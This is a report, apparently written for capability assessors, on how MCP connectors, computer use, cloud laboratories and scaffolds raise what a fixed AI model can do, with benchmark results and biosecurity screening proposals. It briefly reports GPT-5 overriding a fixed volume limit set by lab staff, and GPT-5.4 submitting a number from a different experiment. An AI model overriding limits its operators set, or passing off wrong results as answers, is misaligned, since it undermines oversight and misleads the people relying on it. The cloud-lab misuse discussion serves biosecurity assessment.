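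The foundation exists partly to promote MCP. According to AI Central's *Protocols in Production*, Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded it in December 2025, and Anthropic gave it the protocol. The foundation's post, which also advertises a conference, gives no absolute number, so the January level could have been tiny. OpenAI was also widening MCP support in ChatGPT that summer, and one question can set off several calls. In the foundation's example, a request for help preparing for a meeting leads to calls that check a calendar, search Slack messages and emails, and read documents. The rise is probably real and large, but it does not show that ChatGPT users were doing 98 times as much with tools, or anything new.

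AI Central reports 97 million downloads a month, as of February 2026, of the software kits that developers use to build MCP clients and servers. In July, Anthropic reported more than 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year, while the protocol's own announcement on the same day gave close to half a billion. One developer can account for many downloads, since setting up a new machine usually means downloading the kit again. A newer post, *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), reports more than 2,500 contributors by November 2026. These people work on the protocol project itself, so the number shows little more than that the project is well staffed.

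Even on the most sceptical reading, thousands of working connectors appeared within two years, mostly without any model developer's involvement. An unofficial connector for Google Calendar went up on GitHub on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added its own to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August. Stein uses the case to argue that public connectors give early warning of what the big products will do later. The unofficial connector also let outsiders try that configuration four months before Anthropic shipped it.

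### Computer use

Somebody has to write a connector, and a company may not want one for its product. With computer use, the model avoids this problem by using the product as a person would.

The computer-use loop resembles the one for tools. The scaffold takes a screenshot and gives it to the model with the user's goal. The model chooses an action, such as clicking a point, typing a word or scrolling down. The scaffold carries out the action, waits for the screen to settle and takes another screenshot. This repeats until the model finishes or runs out of steps. A small error in position can spoil a step even if the model has chosen the right button. Some set-ups also supply the accessibility tree, which *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) lists as an optional extra. Operating systems provide this structured description of buttons and menus for aids such as screen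 readers. It could give even a model that can't process images some information about what is on the screen.

Nearly all software written for people has a screen with labelled buttons, so a model that can use a screen can use it, even without the maker's cooperation or knowledge. An old insurance portal with no official way for programs to connect is as easy to reach as a modern one. The model can usually get to a command line too, by opening the terminal program. In one large set of recorded runs, about a quarter of the agents' actions were typing terminal commands, nearly as many as were clicks.

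A model using a computer needs accounts and passwords for most important tasks, and many websites try to block automated visitors. Each step also costs money because the model has to process a new screenshot.

Anthropic offered computer use to its customers in October 2024, with an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI followed with its Computer-Using Agent in January 2025. Products such as Claude Cowork, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw, whose code is public, now browse the web, manage files and operate desktop programs.

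The standard test of computer use has been OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on real operating systems, which *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) dates to 2024. Each task starts from a saved state of a virtual computer, and a script checks the final state to determine whether the agent succeeded. Anthropic reported 14.9% for Claude in October 2024, when it worked from screenshots alone, and OpenAI reported 38.1% for its agent three months later. By 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test. These are different models, so most of the rise comes from new weights, and the scores are weak evidence of how much a fixed model gains from new tools.

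The tasks were also short, at about two minutes each for a person, and high scores on them made agents look more capable than they were. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, is a harder set of 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must read a policy guide, work through an old reimbursement website, find the right amounts in messy receipts, match them to bank records and emails, recover the employee's details from an earlier report, notice a new email that changes the task, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting. The researchers hosted their own copies of sites such as email and banking, partly because live sites change their layout and block bots, and an agent on the open internet would face both problems.

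The results below are from June 2026, and each task was limited to 500 steps. "Several" means the scaffold let the model make several tool calls in one step.

| Model | Calls per step | Tasks fully completed | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | several | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | one | 18.5% | 49.3% | about $76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | several | 18.2% | 48.9% | about $34 |
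| Claude Opus 4.7 | one | 13.9% | 49.1% | about $36 |
| GPT-5.5 | several | 13.0% | 49.5% | about $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | one | 8.3% | 41.5% | about $22 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | one | 2.8% | 21.5% | about $4 |

The best agent finished about one task in five. Dividing its cost per task by its success rate gives roughly $350 per finished task. Success fell steeply as tasks got longer, and none of the models that XLANG Lab compared by task length finished any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. The agents were mostly competent at clicking and coding, but they lost track of instructions, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and failed to check their work.

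Allowing several calls per step raised Opus 4.7's completion rate from 13.9% to 18.2% with the same weights, but hardly changed the partial score. The gain is about five of 108 tasks, so chance could account for a good part of it.

*RSIAgent* (2026) defines the partial score as the average task score, where each task is scored from 0 to 1, and the completion rate as the share of tasks that score 1. If an expense claim has 27 equally weighted checkpoints and the agent gets 20 right but never submits the form, it gets 74% of the partial credit for that task and nothing towards the completion rate.

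OpenAI reported 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for GPT-6 Astra when it launched the model in September 2026. That figure counts partial credit, so the nearer comparison is with Opus 4.8's 54.8%, not its 20.6%. Even that comparison works only if both models faced the same tasks. They may not have, because the benchmark has had more than one release and some researchers report only an 82-task subset that runs offline. The partial score also doesn't show how many tasks Astra finished. In the table, four set-ups have partial scores between 48.9% and 49.5%, but their completion rates range from 13.0% to 18.5%.

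In a dangerous-capability assessment, whether to measure full completion or partial progress depends on the threat. If a model attacks a computer system on its own and stalls before the last step, the attack may achieve nothing. If a person is supervising, a model that does three quarters of the work still saves that person a lot of time.

Scaffolds can also combine computer use with connectors. The scaffold in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) clicks and types through an MCP server inside the virtual computer, and also gives the agent a command line. Anyone whose host supports MCP can add screen control the same way they would add a weather service.

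### Which connectors matter

Most connectors are harmless, so the growth figures are arguably weak evidence of danger. About two thirds of the tools in Stein's study serve software development and other IT work, and about half of all the tools can only look up information. In *The Zuplo State of MCP Report* (josh, 2026), a software vendor's survey of people who build with MCP, 58% said they were wrapping an existing API, which programs could already use to send requests to a service. Too many tools can also make agents perform worse. Developers quoted in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) complained that tools failed because their descriptions were too long, and that it was hard to find the right tool among many.

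The more serious point is that many new tools are redundant. If assessors tested a model with a command line and open internet access, a new connector for a flight-booking site adds almost nothing to what the model can do, because it could already have written a short program to query the site or used a browser. On this view, an assessor who includes a few general-purpose tools has covered thousands of narrow ones in advance, and the number of servers in the registry is irrelevant.

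This seems largely right, and it helps to pick out the connectors that do matter. General-purpose tools such as browser control and code execution matter a lot for any assessment that left them out. They were only 14% of the tools Stein found, but they accounted for 45% of downloads, and their share of monthly downloads grew from 41% to 50% over the sixteen months. Tools that act on the world, as opposed to reading or analysing it, went from 27% to 65% of downloads over the same period, mainly because of browser and computer control. So the tools that add the most to what a model can do are also the ones whose use has grown. (Downloads only show that someone installed a tool, and Stein could match download data to just 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. The trend probably describes what developers were trying out better than it describes everyday use.)

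A command line and a browser also don't give a model money, an account at a company that checks its customers, confidential files or a machine in the physical world. Connectors can supply these if the person setting them up has them. Stein counted 47 servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, many of them for cryptocurrency. Outside finance, established companies offered few connectors for high-stakes work, and those tended to handle the safer parts of a job, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions. Private connectors may do more, but nobody has counted them.

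A connector can also make a model more reliable at a task it could already do. Ghidra is a free program that security researchers use to take apart compiled software, and one of the connectors in Stein's data lets a model operate it. A model with a command line could in principle install Ghidra and learn to run it, but a good connector saves it a long series of steps, any of which could go wrong. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any failure ruins the job, a 300-step task succeeds about 5% of the time and a 30-step task about 74%. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so the true difference should be smaller. The OSWorld 2.0 results also suggest that reducing the number of steps would solve only part of the problem, since the agents there failed mostly at keeping track of the whole task. A connector that checks results or records what remains to be done might help with that,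 but a calendar connector won't.

None of these studies measures how much the growing number of connectors has increased what a given model can do. Stein says the study doesn't measure risk directly. Most of the others count servers, inspect their code or test whether they start. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reviewed earlier research on MCP projects and reports that none of it tracks even how adoption changes over time. *MCPEvol-Bench* comes closest because it tests how well agents cope when servers change, but it doesn't test whether they gain new abilities.

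To isolate that growth, researchers would have to run one fixed model on the same dangerous tasks with the best connectors available in, say, January 2025 and again with the best from February 2026. The model would need a command line and a browser in both runs, or the result would mostly show the value of those two tools. This test is still possible for locally installed connectors, since old versions of many servers remain on GitHub. It is often too late for remote connectors, because a server that has changed or shut down no longer offers what it did in January 2025.

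## Cloud laboratories and remotely controlled instruments

A model with a browser and a command line can advise on a biology experiment, but someone with equipment and lab skills has to carry it out. A cloud laboratory does much of that work for its customers, who send instructions through software and get measurements back, so a scaffold developer can add one as a tool for the model.

### From the order to the data

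Transcriptic, founded in 2012, had one of the first commercial cloud laboratories. Its robots worked in enclosed units, each about the length and width of a parking space and containing about 20 devices, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019).

*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes how a customer orders an experiment. A new customer creates a profile with personal details, a commercial or academic affiliation and payment information. The customer then plans the experiment in the provider's software, which translates the plan into code for the machines. The materials can come from the provider's stock, from another company, or from the customer by post.

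Providers review orders to different degrees, but somebody must at least confirm that the instruments can run them. *Safe-SDL* (2026) reports that Emerald Cloud Lab, an American provider, also requires users to authenticate and checks commands against authorised experiment definitions. Brockmann and colleagues report that press and journal articles about misuse have led at least some providers to screen the types of experiment that customers request.

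The robots then run the code. According to the review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, technicians still do the tasks that are too hard to automate or not worth the effort. Many providers show customers the data almost as it arrives, so customers can often change an experiment while it is running. At the end, the provider compiles the data into a report and sometimes ships back any products of the experiment. The review also cites Emerald's own figures of 46,620 samples a year for a customer who fully uses a subscription and 8,880 for a traditional laboratory. But customers have trouble inspecting how the laboratory handled their samples and working out why a run failed.

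### What the model takes over

Without a model, a customer must know enough science to choose an experiment, know the provider's software well enough to order it, and be able to decide from the results what to try next. A language model can do part of each task, using the same loop as in the packing example. The scaffold gives the model the instruments' documentation, the model writes an order, and the provider's software accepts it or returns an error. Hours or days later, the scaffold adds the measurements to the model's input, and the model writes the next order.

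The customer still has to supply the account, the money and any unusual materials. In the published demonstrations, specialists also did much more.

### Coscientist

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) described Coscientist, an early system of this kind, nine months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Emerald Cloud Lab, gave GPT-4 tools to search the internet and technical documentation, run code and operate laboratory equipment. According to *AutoLabs*, a later paper on automated chemistry, a planning component built on GPT-4 broke a goal into steps, looked up how the hardware worked, and sent commands to cloud laboratories and liquid handlers (robots that dispense small volumes).

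The team tried Coscientist on six tasks. In one, it improved the conditions for a palladium-catalysed cross-coupling, a widely used reaction for joining two molecules. *Materials science in the era of large language models* notes that people had to intervene by hand to carry out the experiment. The six tasks show that outsiders could connect a released model to instruments, but they are too few to measure how much the connection added to what the model could do.

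### The OpenAI and Ginkgo experiment

The largest demonstration so far used GPT-5 and the Boston cloud laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes the work by staff of OpenAI and Ginkgo. They aimed to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. The mixture has many ingredients that affect one another, so finding a cheap recipe takes many trials. The test protein glows green, which makes its yield easy to measure.

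GPT-5 designed plates of 384 small wells, each plate holding 78 different mixtures in four copies, along with controls. A validation program rejected any design that the laboratory could not physically run, and Ginkgo's software converted the rest into instructions for the robots. The robots filled the wells, incubated the plates and measured the glow, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round.

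| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 worked without examples or earlier results |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, a computer, analysis software, the best earlier study, fuller laboratory data; improved DNA and cell extract |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Similar to round 3 |
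| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A different way of choosing among GPT-5's designs |

The rounds add up to 480 plates. Smith and colleagues report 29,527 mixtures for them, although their figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. Over the whole six months, they ran more than 580 plates and tested 36,000 mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives these totals for the six rounds. Both accounts also use "reactions" loosely. With four copies of each mixture, 36,000 mixtures make about 144,000 reactions, which fits the paper's figure of almost 150,000 data points.

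The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the best published recipe at $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. The comparison uses the same unit prices for both recipes wherever the earlier study gave them. The robots contributed less to the $422 figure than the headline suggests, because it comes from reactions that staff ran by hand in small tubes. The same recipe made about a tenth as much protein in the robots' 384-well plates. Part of the saving also seems to come from choices that GPT-5 didn't make, since cell extract and DNA accounted for over 90% of the earlier recipe's cost and the standard set-up used less of both in every reaction. When the team tried one of the top recipes on twelve other proteins, a standard laboratory test detected six of them and a more sensitive one detected nine.

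People also did a lot of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols that ran the robots, and GPT-5 could only fill in designs within limits they had set. The staff prepared and loaded the materials and bought the ingredients GPT-5 asked for. They reformulated some stock solutions after GPT-5 reported inconsistent results in its notes, and they improved the DNA and cell extract between rounds. OpenAI lists the need for human oversight among the limitations.

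GPT-5 made few serious mistakes within those limits. Two of the 480 plates had basic design flaws. In one, GPT-5 overrode a fixed volume to make room for more ingredients, and the staff changed the validation program to prevent this. In the other, a unit conversion error left only two ingredients in each well.

Cost and yield both improved sharply in round 3, when GPT-5 gained access to the internet, a computer and the earlier study. Smith and colleagues think the tools helped, and OpenAI's earlier work found gains from tools on other tests. But the improved DNA and cell extract were introduced at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the tools. A control group of plates that GPT-5 designed without the new tools, but with the improved materials, would have separated the effect of the tools from that of the materials.

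### Interfaces in 2026

Newer systems give models more direct control than GPT-5 had at Ginkgo. The agent in *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6. It edits protocols as structured text, which the software also displays as a diagram that a scientist can correct. It can submit single tasks, whole protocols or long optimisation campaigns, check a device's state, and call its functions when the scientist tells it to. A laboratory could offer the same functions through an MCP server.

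*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, a software layer that addresses practical failures like those Ginkgo's staff had to handle. In the developers' own case studies, agents used VERID to find position and volume errors in simulation before a run, resume after a hardware fault without wasting materials, and design tests to find out why measurements were biased. If such a layer works elsewhere, it would reduce the need for experienced operators.

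Some cloud laboratories also let customers use a language model in the laboratory's software to adjust experiments between cycles. The model's developer may not know which instruments the model can access.

### What a written test leaves out

Many tests of a model's biological ability consist of questions. According to Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, well-known tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench measure factual knowledge and short tasks in structured digital settings. A high score suggests that a model can describe an experiment, but doesn't show whether it can write an order that a robot will accept, or whether it can recognise from the measurements that something went wrong.

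A low score can also mislead, because a model that gets its first answer wrong may do better once it has data. GPT-5 based its round 0 designs at Ginkgo only on what was in its weights, so that round is the closest to a written test. The record recipes came later, after thousands of measurements.

Developers have started to test agents on more than text. *ABC-Bench* (2026) is a set of biology tasks for agents, and system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI report results from it. In one task, the agent gets a command line, biology software and web search, and must write a program for a liquid-handling robot. An automatic grader checks whether the program runs and whether details such as the volumes are right. The agents matched or exceeded the human experts overall. This is good evidence that agents can write instructions for a robot, but because the grader marks the program itself, the agent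 doesn't have to interpret a disappointing measurement and try again.

The 20 business days in the EU's code of practice would be too short to test the full loop thoroughly, because rounds 3 to 5 at Ginkgo took two months.

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, studied a related route, the use of specialised biological software. They found that agents could take the first steps in using this software, which could lower the expertise an actor needs, and recommended targeted tests of what agents can design with it.

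### A trial with novices at the bench

The best evidence that language models add little in the laboratory comes from Hong and colleagues. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet only. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

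Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did better on the cell-culture task, at 68.8% against 55.3%, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of that group reached the step. Combining all the tasks after the fact, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

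Too few people finished for the main comparison to show much. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they saw, the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The result is compatible with models somewhat lowering the completion rate or more than doubling it. It is still evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn most novices into competent virologists in two months.

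The trial didn't test automated laboratories. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a good estimate of the effect once people combine models with tools that automate laboratory work. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model, and the researchers suggest that video may teach hand skills better than text. Robots would make many of those skills unnecessary.

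Hand skills were only part of the difficulty. In the cloning task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. The group with models made their first requests for materials sooner, but got them right about as often as the other group. A robot would carry out an experiment whether or not it was well chosen. A model could revise its order after a measurement showed the failure, but the participants could also see their failures and had unlimited attempts. The advantage of automation would have to come from running far more attempts, or from a model that learned more from each failure than a novice does.

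In another respect, the trial was less restrictive than a real cloud laboratory, because participants could use the equipment and materials freely and no provider asked what they wanted to make.

To measure the effect of automation, researchers would need four groups: internet only, internet and a model, internet and an automated laboratory, and all three. If completion stayed near 5%, groups of 75 would again be too small.

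### Cost, suitability and the provider's questions

*No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people overestimate cloud labs. It names three main commercial providers: Emerald, Ginkgo and Strateos (formerly Transcriptic). RAND counted 15 cloud-laboratory organisations in 2025, but the essay's author thinks most are internal platforms that outside scientists can't use. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Emerald and Ginkgo each have their own software for specifying experiments, and new customers have to work with the provider's staff to get a protocol running.

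Because of its cost, the same cloud laboratory can raise C(t), the best performance an actor can get from a model, for a government or a rich company and leave it unchanged for a lone novice. Assessors who consider only individuals with little money could reasonably leave cloud laboratories out for now, but price is not a reason to leave them out of assessments of states.

According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), cloud laboratories work best when a protocol consists of established operations, and worse when an expert has to improvise or use custom-built apparatus. Cell-free protein synthesis, with thousands of small variations on one procedure, is close to ideal. The forum essay describes the workflow that Hong and colleagues modelled as too bespoke for a cloud laboratory, and expresses more concern about contract research organisations, where human staff do experiments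 to order. Throughput is also limited, and when Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some incubations ran for up to 30 hours instead of 20.

Brockmann and colleagues add that a cloud laboratory could help only with the development and testing stages of a weapons programme. An actor would still have to produce the agent in quantity and find a way to spread it, and large-scale production in a cloud laboratory would very probably attract attention. They wrote in May 2025 that users still needed laboratory experience to define an experiment and anticipate how it might fail. Of these limits, the need for experience seems the most likely to weaken, because better models and software such as VERID reduce it directly.

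Customer checks are harder to assess. According to the forum essay, anyone trying to make a pathogen would probably face awkward conversations with the provider, and starting with a cloud laboratory is currently more like becoming a client than opening an account. Brockmann and colleagues, however, doubt that a provider can always verify a claimed university affiliation, and note that a covert state programme could use a real university as cover. Work on new, unlisted agents gives a provider few warning signs.

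The long consultations are a safeguard partly because the software is hard to use. If models make it easy to use, providers could take on customers they have hardly spoken to, and would then have to replace the consultations with deliberate checks.

### Proposals for screening

Most proposals start from the screening that DNA manufacturers already do, in which they compare an ordered sequence with known dangerous ones and check who is ordering. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, recommends that the law require manufacturers to screen all orders longer than 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), including private ones, verify customers, and report those who fail the legitimacy checks.

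Researchers have shown that AI design tools could produce variants of dangerous proteins that existing similarity-based screening methods did not reliably detect. They disclosed the problem responsibly, and revised methods detected the variants much better, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The review also recommends building controls into benchtop machines that make DNA without a supplier, and monitoring across orders, since checking each order separately can miss a hazard that a customer has split among several.

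A cloud laboratory receives instructions as well as sequences, and an ordinary material can be part of a dangerous experiment. The forum essay therefore recommends that providers screen both instructions and sequences, verify customers, and agree on common standards so that a refused customer can't simply switch suppliers. The validation program at Ginkgo did none of this, because it was meant to reject designs that were badly specified or that the machines couldn't run. A provider could put a hazard check at the same point. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* proposes a similar check, an automatic reviewer that would flag protocols for making new DNA or RNA and send them for screening by function as well as by similarity.

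*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that an AI system independent of the agent placing the order screen each sequence by predicting the structure of what it would make. Human committees would decide on complex protocols in sensitive areas. The paper concedes that securing cloud laboratories may not be enough if an agent can send the request to unregulated equipment elsewhere. Such equipment is already fairly cheap. The forum essay mentions liquid handlers for about $16,000 that a coding agent can control, though their owner still needs to know biology and fix hardware problems.

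Export controls, the traditional tool against weapons programmes, are poorly suited to cloud laboratories. Brockmann and colleagues explain that an experiment may require only data to cross a border, that the exemption for basic research could cover much of that data, and that states disagree on whether online access to software counts as an export. They mainly recommend that authorities contact providers and explain the risks and obligations. The laboratories' detailed logs could help investigators afterwards, but prosecutors in many states must also prove intent, which is difficult when a customer has only uploaded code.

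Screening could also happen earlier, when an agent designs the work. *BioFirewall* (2026) checks an agent's structured plan against data on biological hazards and issues a "passport" if the plan is acceptable. It doesn't cover what a laboratory does afterwards, so a provider that accepted the passport would still have to confirm that the protocol it received matched the plan.

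## How much a scaffold changes what the same model can do

A connector gives a model access to something new, such as a payment service or a laboratory. The rest of the scaffold determines what text the model reads at each step and what happens to its output. On a long job, these choices can determine whether the model succeeds. Researchers measure their effect by keeping the model's weights fixed and changing the scaffold.

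### The parts of a modern scaffold

The packing example needed only a loop and one tool. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who studied scaffolds using data from a public leaderboard, list many other parts a scaffold can have, including memory, management of the context window, prompts, calls to other models, and ways of combining several answers.

On a long job, the record of commands and results eventually exceeds the context window. A crude scaffold drops the oldest text. A scaffold with context compaction has the model summarise the job so far, then replaces the full record with the summary. Suppose an agent learns at step 20 that a server rejects file names with spaces, and has to upload a file at step 300. If the scaffold dropped step 20, the agent has to discover the rule again. If the scaffold used compaction, a good summary would still include the rule, though a bad one might not.

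Memory is text that the scaffold stores outside the context window, usually in files or a database, and retrieves when the model needs it. AutoGPT used a database for this in 2023. Many current models also write private reasoning before they act, and a scaffold can keep that reasoning for later steps or discard it.

Some scaffolds make the model write a plan first. The plan stays in the text the model reads at each step, so it is less likely to skip a part or forget the goal, which was a common failure in OSWorld 2.0. But a plan written before the model has opened any files may rest on wrong guesses.

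Retries help because a long job has many steps where an error can occur. In the earlier calculation, a 300-step task with a 99% success rate per step succeeded about 5% of the time. If the scaffold catches four out of five errors and the second try always works, the failure rate per step falls to 0.2% and the whole task succeeds about 55% of the time.

A scaffold can also run several copies of a model at once. The main agent might have one copy read fifty files and return a one-paragraph summary. That copy has its own context window, so the files don't fill up the main agent's. However, each copy starts with only the information the main agent gives it.

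With answer selection, the scaffold collects several attempts and picks one. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. The scaffold still has to pick out a correct answer, and if it chooses at random, the success rate stays at 30%. Selection therefore works best when answers are easy to check, as with code that can be run against tests.

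All of these parts help a model organise, repeat and check things it can already do, so a scaffold can't select a correct answer that the model never produces.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published an early experiment on how much capability people could draw out of a model after an assessment. It used 195 tasks in 12 groups, including fixing broken servers, small programming jobs, questions that needed web research, and two beginner-level hacking exercises.

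METR tested GPT-4 before and after OpenAI's post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Both versions used the same basic scaffold, which could only run commands and Python code. The raw version completed 5% of the tasks (±2 points), and the post-trained June 2023 release completed 30% (±6). METR found this gain comparable to the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

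METR then kept the June 2023 version and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's own format for messages and tool requests, and added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions, chose the best. With this scaffold, the model completed 38% of the tasks, again with a margin of 6 points. The 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

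This is the best evidence that outsiders can't add much to a model after its developer has trained it well. METR drew that conclusion tentatively and expected that substantial improvement was still possible. It had tried only some of the obvious techniques, and could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's restricted service. The margins of error are also wide enough that the data are consistent with a gain about twice as large.

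METR also found that a scaffold can make a model perform worse. The same model did noticeably worse in an August 2023 release of AutoGPT and in a scaffold built with LangChain than in METR's basic scaffold.

### One model, half the tasks or nearly all of them

Much larger differences have turned up since. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested agents on CORE-Bench, where an agent gets the code and data behind a published research paper and has to run them and report a particular result. The researchers first read records of earlier runs and found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that an agent could pass by a shortcut. They corrected or removed these and added new ones to make v1.1, which has 39 tasks.

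The table compares three models run in several scaffolds. CORE-Agent is an open-source scaffold written for this benchmark, and OpenCode is a general open-source one. The last column shows the scaffold made by each model's developer (Codex CLI for OpenAI's model and Claude Code for Anthropic's).

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |
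| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |

GPT-5.4 completed 20 of the 39 tasks in CORE-Agent and 37 in Codex CLI, at the same medium reasoning effort. That gap is far too large to be chance. The 95% intervals run from 36.2% to 66.1% and from 83.1% to 98.6%. Most of the other gaps in the table amount to a few tasks, and the reasoning settings also varied between some of the runs. (GPT-5.4 ran at high effort in OpenCode, for example.)

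According to the records, the problem in CORE-Agent was that GPT-5.4 often took its answer from an image of a chart instead of from the program's text output. It did this in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. Reading a chart worked well after the original code had run properly, but it gave the right answer only about half the time when an agent had abandoned the code and used the chart as a fallback.

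In one task, the links to the data pointed to a folder that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent left them broken, searched the web for the paper's published results, and submitted a number from a different experiment. In Codex CLI, the same model started the program, worked out that a very long file path was making it crash, and finished the task. Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent found and fixed the broken links. So the task was possible in CORE-Agent, but GPT-5.4 handled the scaffold's problems much less well than Opus 4.6 did.

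Across all the scaffolds, agents succeeded 95.2% of the time when they found the cause of a problem and fixed it, and 67.8% of the time when they rewrote the paper's code from scratch. Agents in Codex CLI made direct fixes in 82% of cases, compared with 49% in CORE-Agent. Hard problems probably lead to more rewriting, so the scaffold may not explain all of the difference in success, but a similar difference appeared when the researchers looked only at tasks where agents had tried both approaches.

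For each of the 39 tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in at least one of the three scaffolds, and so did Opus 4.5. An assessor who could choose the best scaffold for each task would therefore have reported 100% for both models. That score overstates the value of choosing a scaffold, because running a model in three scaffolds also gives it three tries, and the model would have solved some tasks on a second try in the same scaffold.

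Running several copies of the model made no clear difference. GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI scored 94.9% without helper agents, and 94.9%, 97.4%, 92.3% and 97.4% with up to one, three, six and nine helpers. However, scores this close to 100% left little room for improvement.

### Whether stronger models need less help

Before running the tests for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) wrote down a prediction that scaffolds would matter less as models improve, because a strong model can plan and check its own work. If so, assessments would miss less of what a good scaffold adds over time.

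GAIA is a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts at each. He ran five models in each of three scaffolds. In the first, a standard loop, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, it acts as planner, worker and reviewer in turn. In the third, it writes a full plan and then carries it out.

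The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. A software fault on Anthropic's side crashed many of the Claude runs. The middle columns leave out the affected runs, and the last column counts them as failures.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, crashes counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
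| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The prediction held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the strongest model depended least on its scaffold. It failed on the harder questions, where Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model in the test, had the largest gap between scaffolds, scoring 84% in its best and 56% in its worst. A plausible explanation is that Opus could answer the easy questions in any scaffold, but on the hard ones it often had the necessary abilities and failed to organise them. GPT-5.5, however, hardly depended on its scaffold at either level of difficulty.

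The 28-point figure probably overstates how much the scaffold's structure contributes. Leaving out the crashed runs may remove harder questions from some scaffolds and not others, so the true gap probably lies between 14 and 28. The standard loop also had a web browser instead of the search tool and text editor that the other scaffolds had. Opus gained almost the same amount from both of the other scaffolds, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from planning and how much from search. Starace also turned off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have made written plans more useful. Finally, the best of three noisy scores will exceed the worst even if the scaffolds are equally good.

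Even 14 points is a large difference when the model itself hasn't changed. Starace also cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

### Two settings on ARC-AGI-3

The clearest example of a single scaffold component making a difference comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games whose rules an agent has to work out by playing. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number that people took, and a game can last hundreds of actions, so what the agent remembers matters a great deal.

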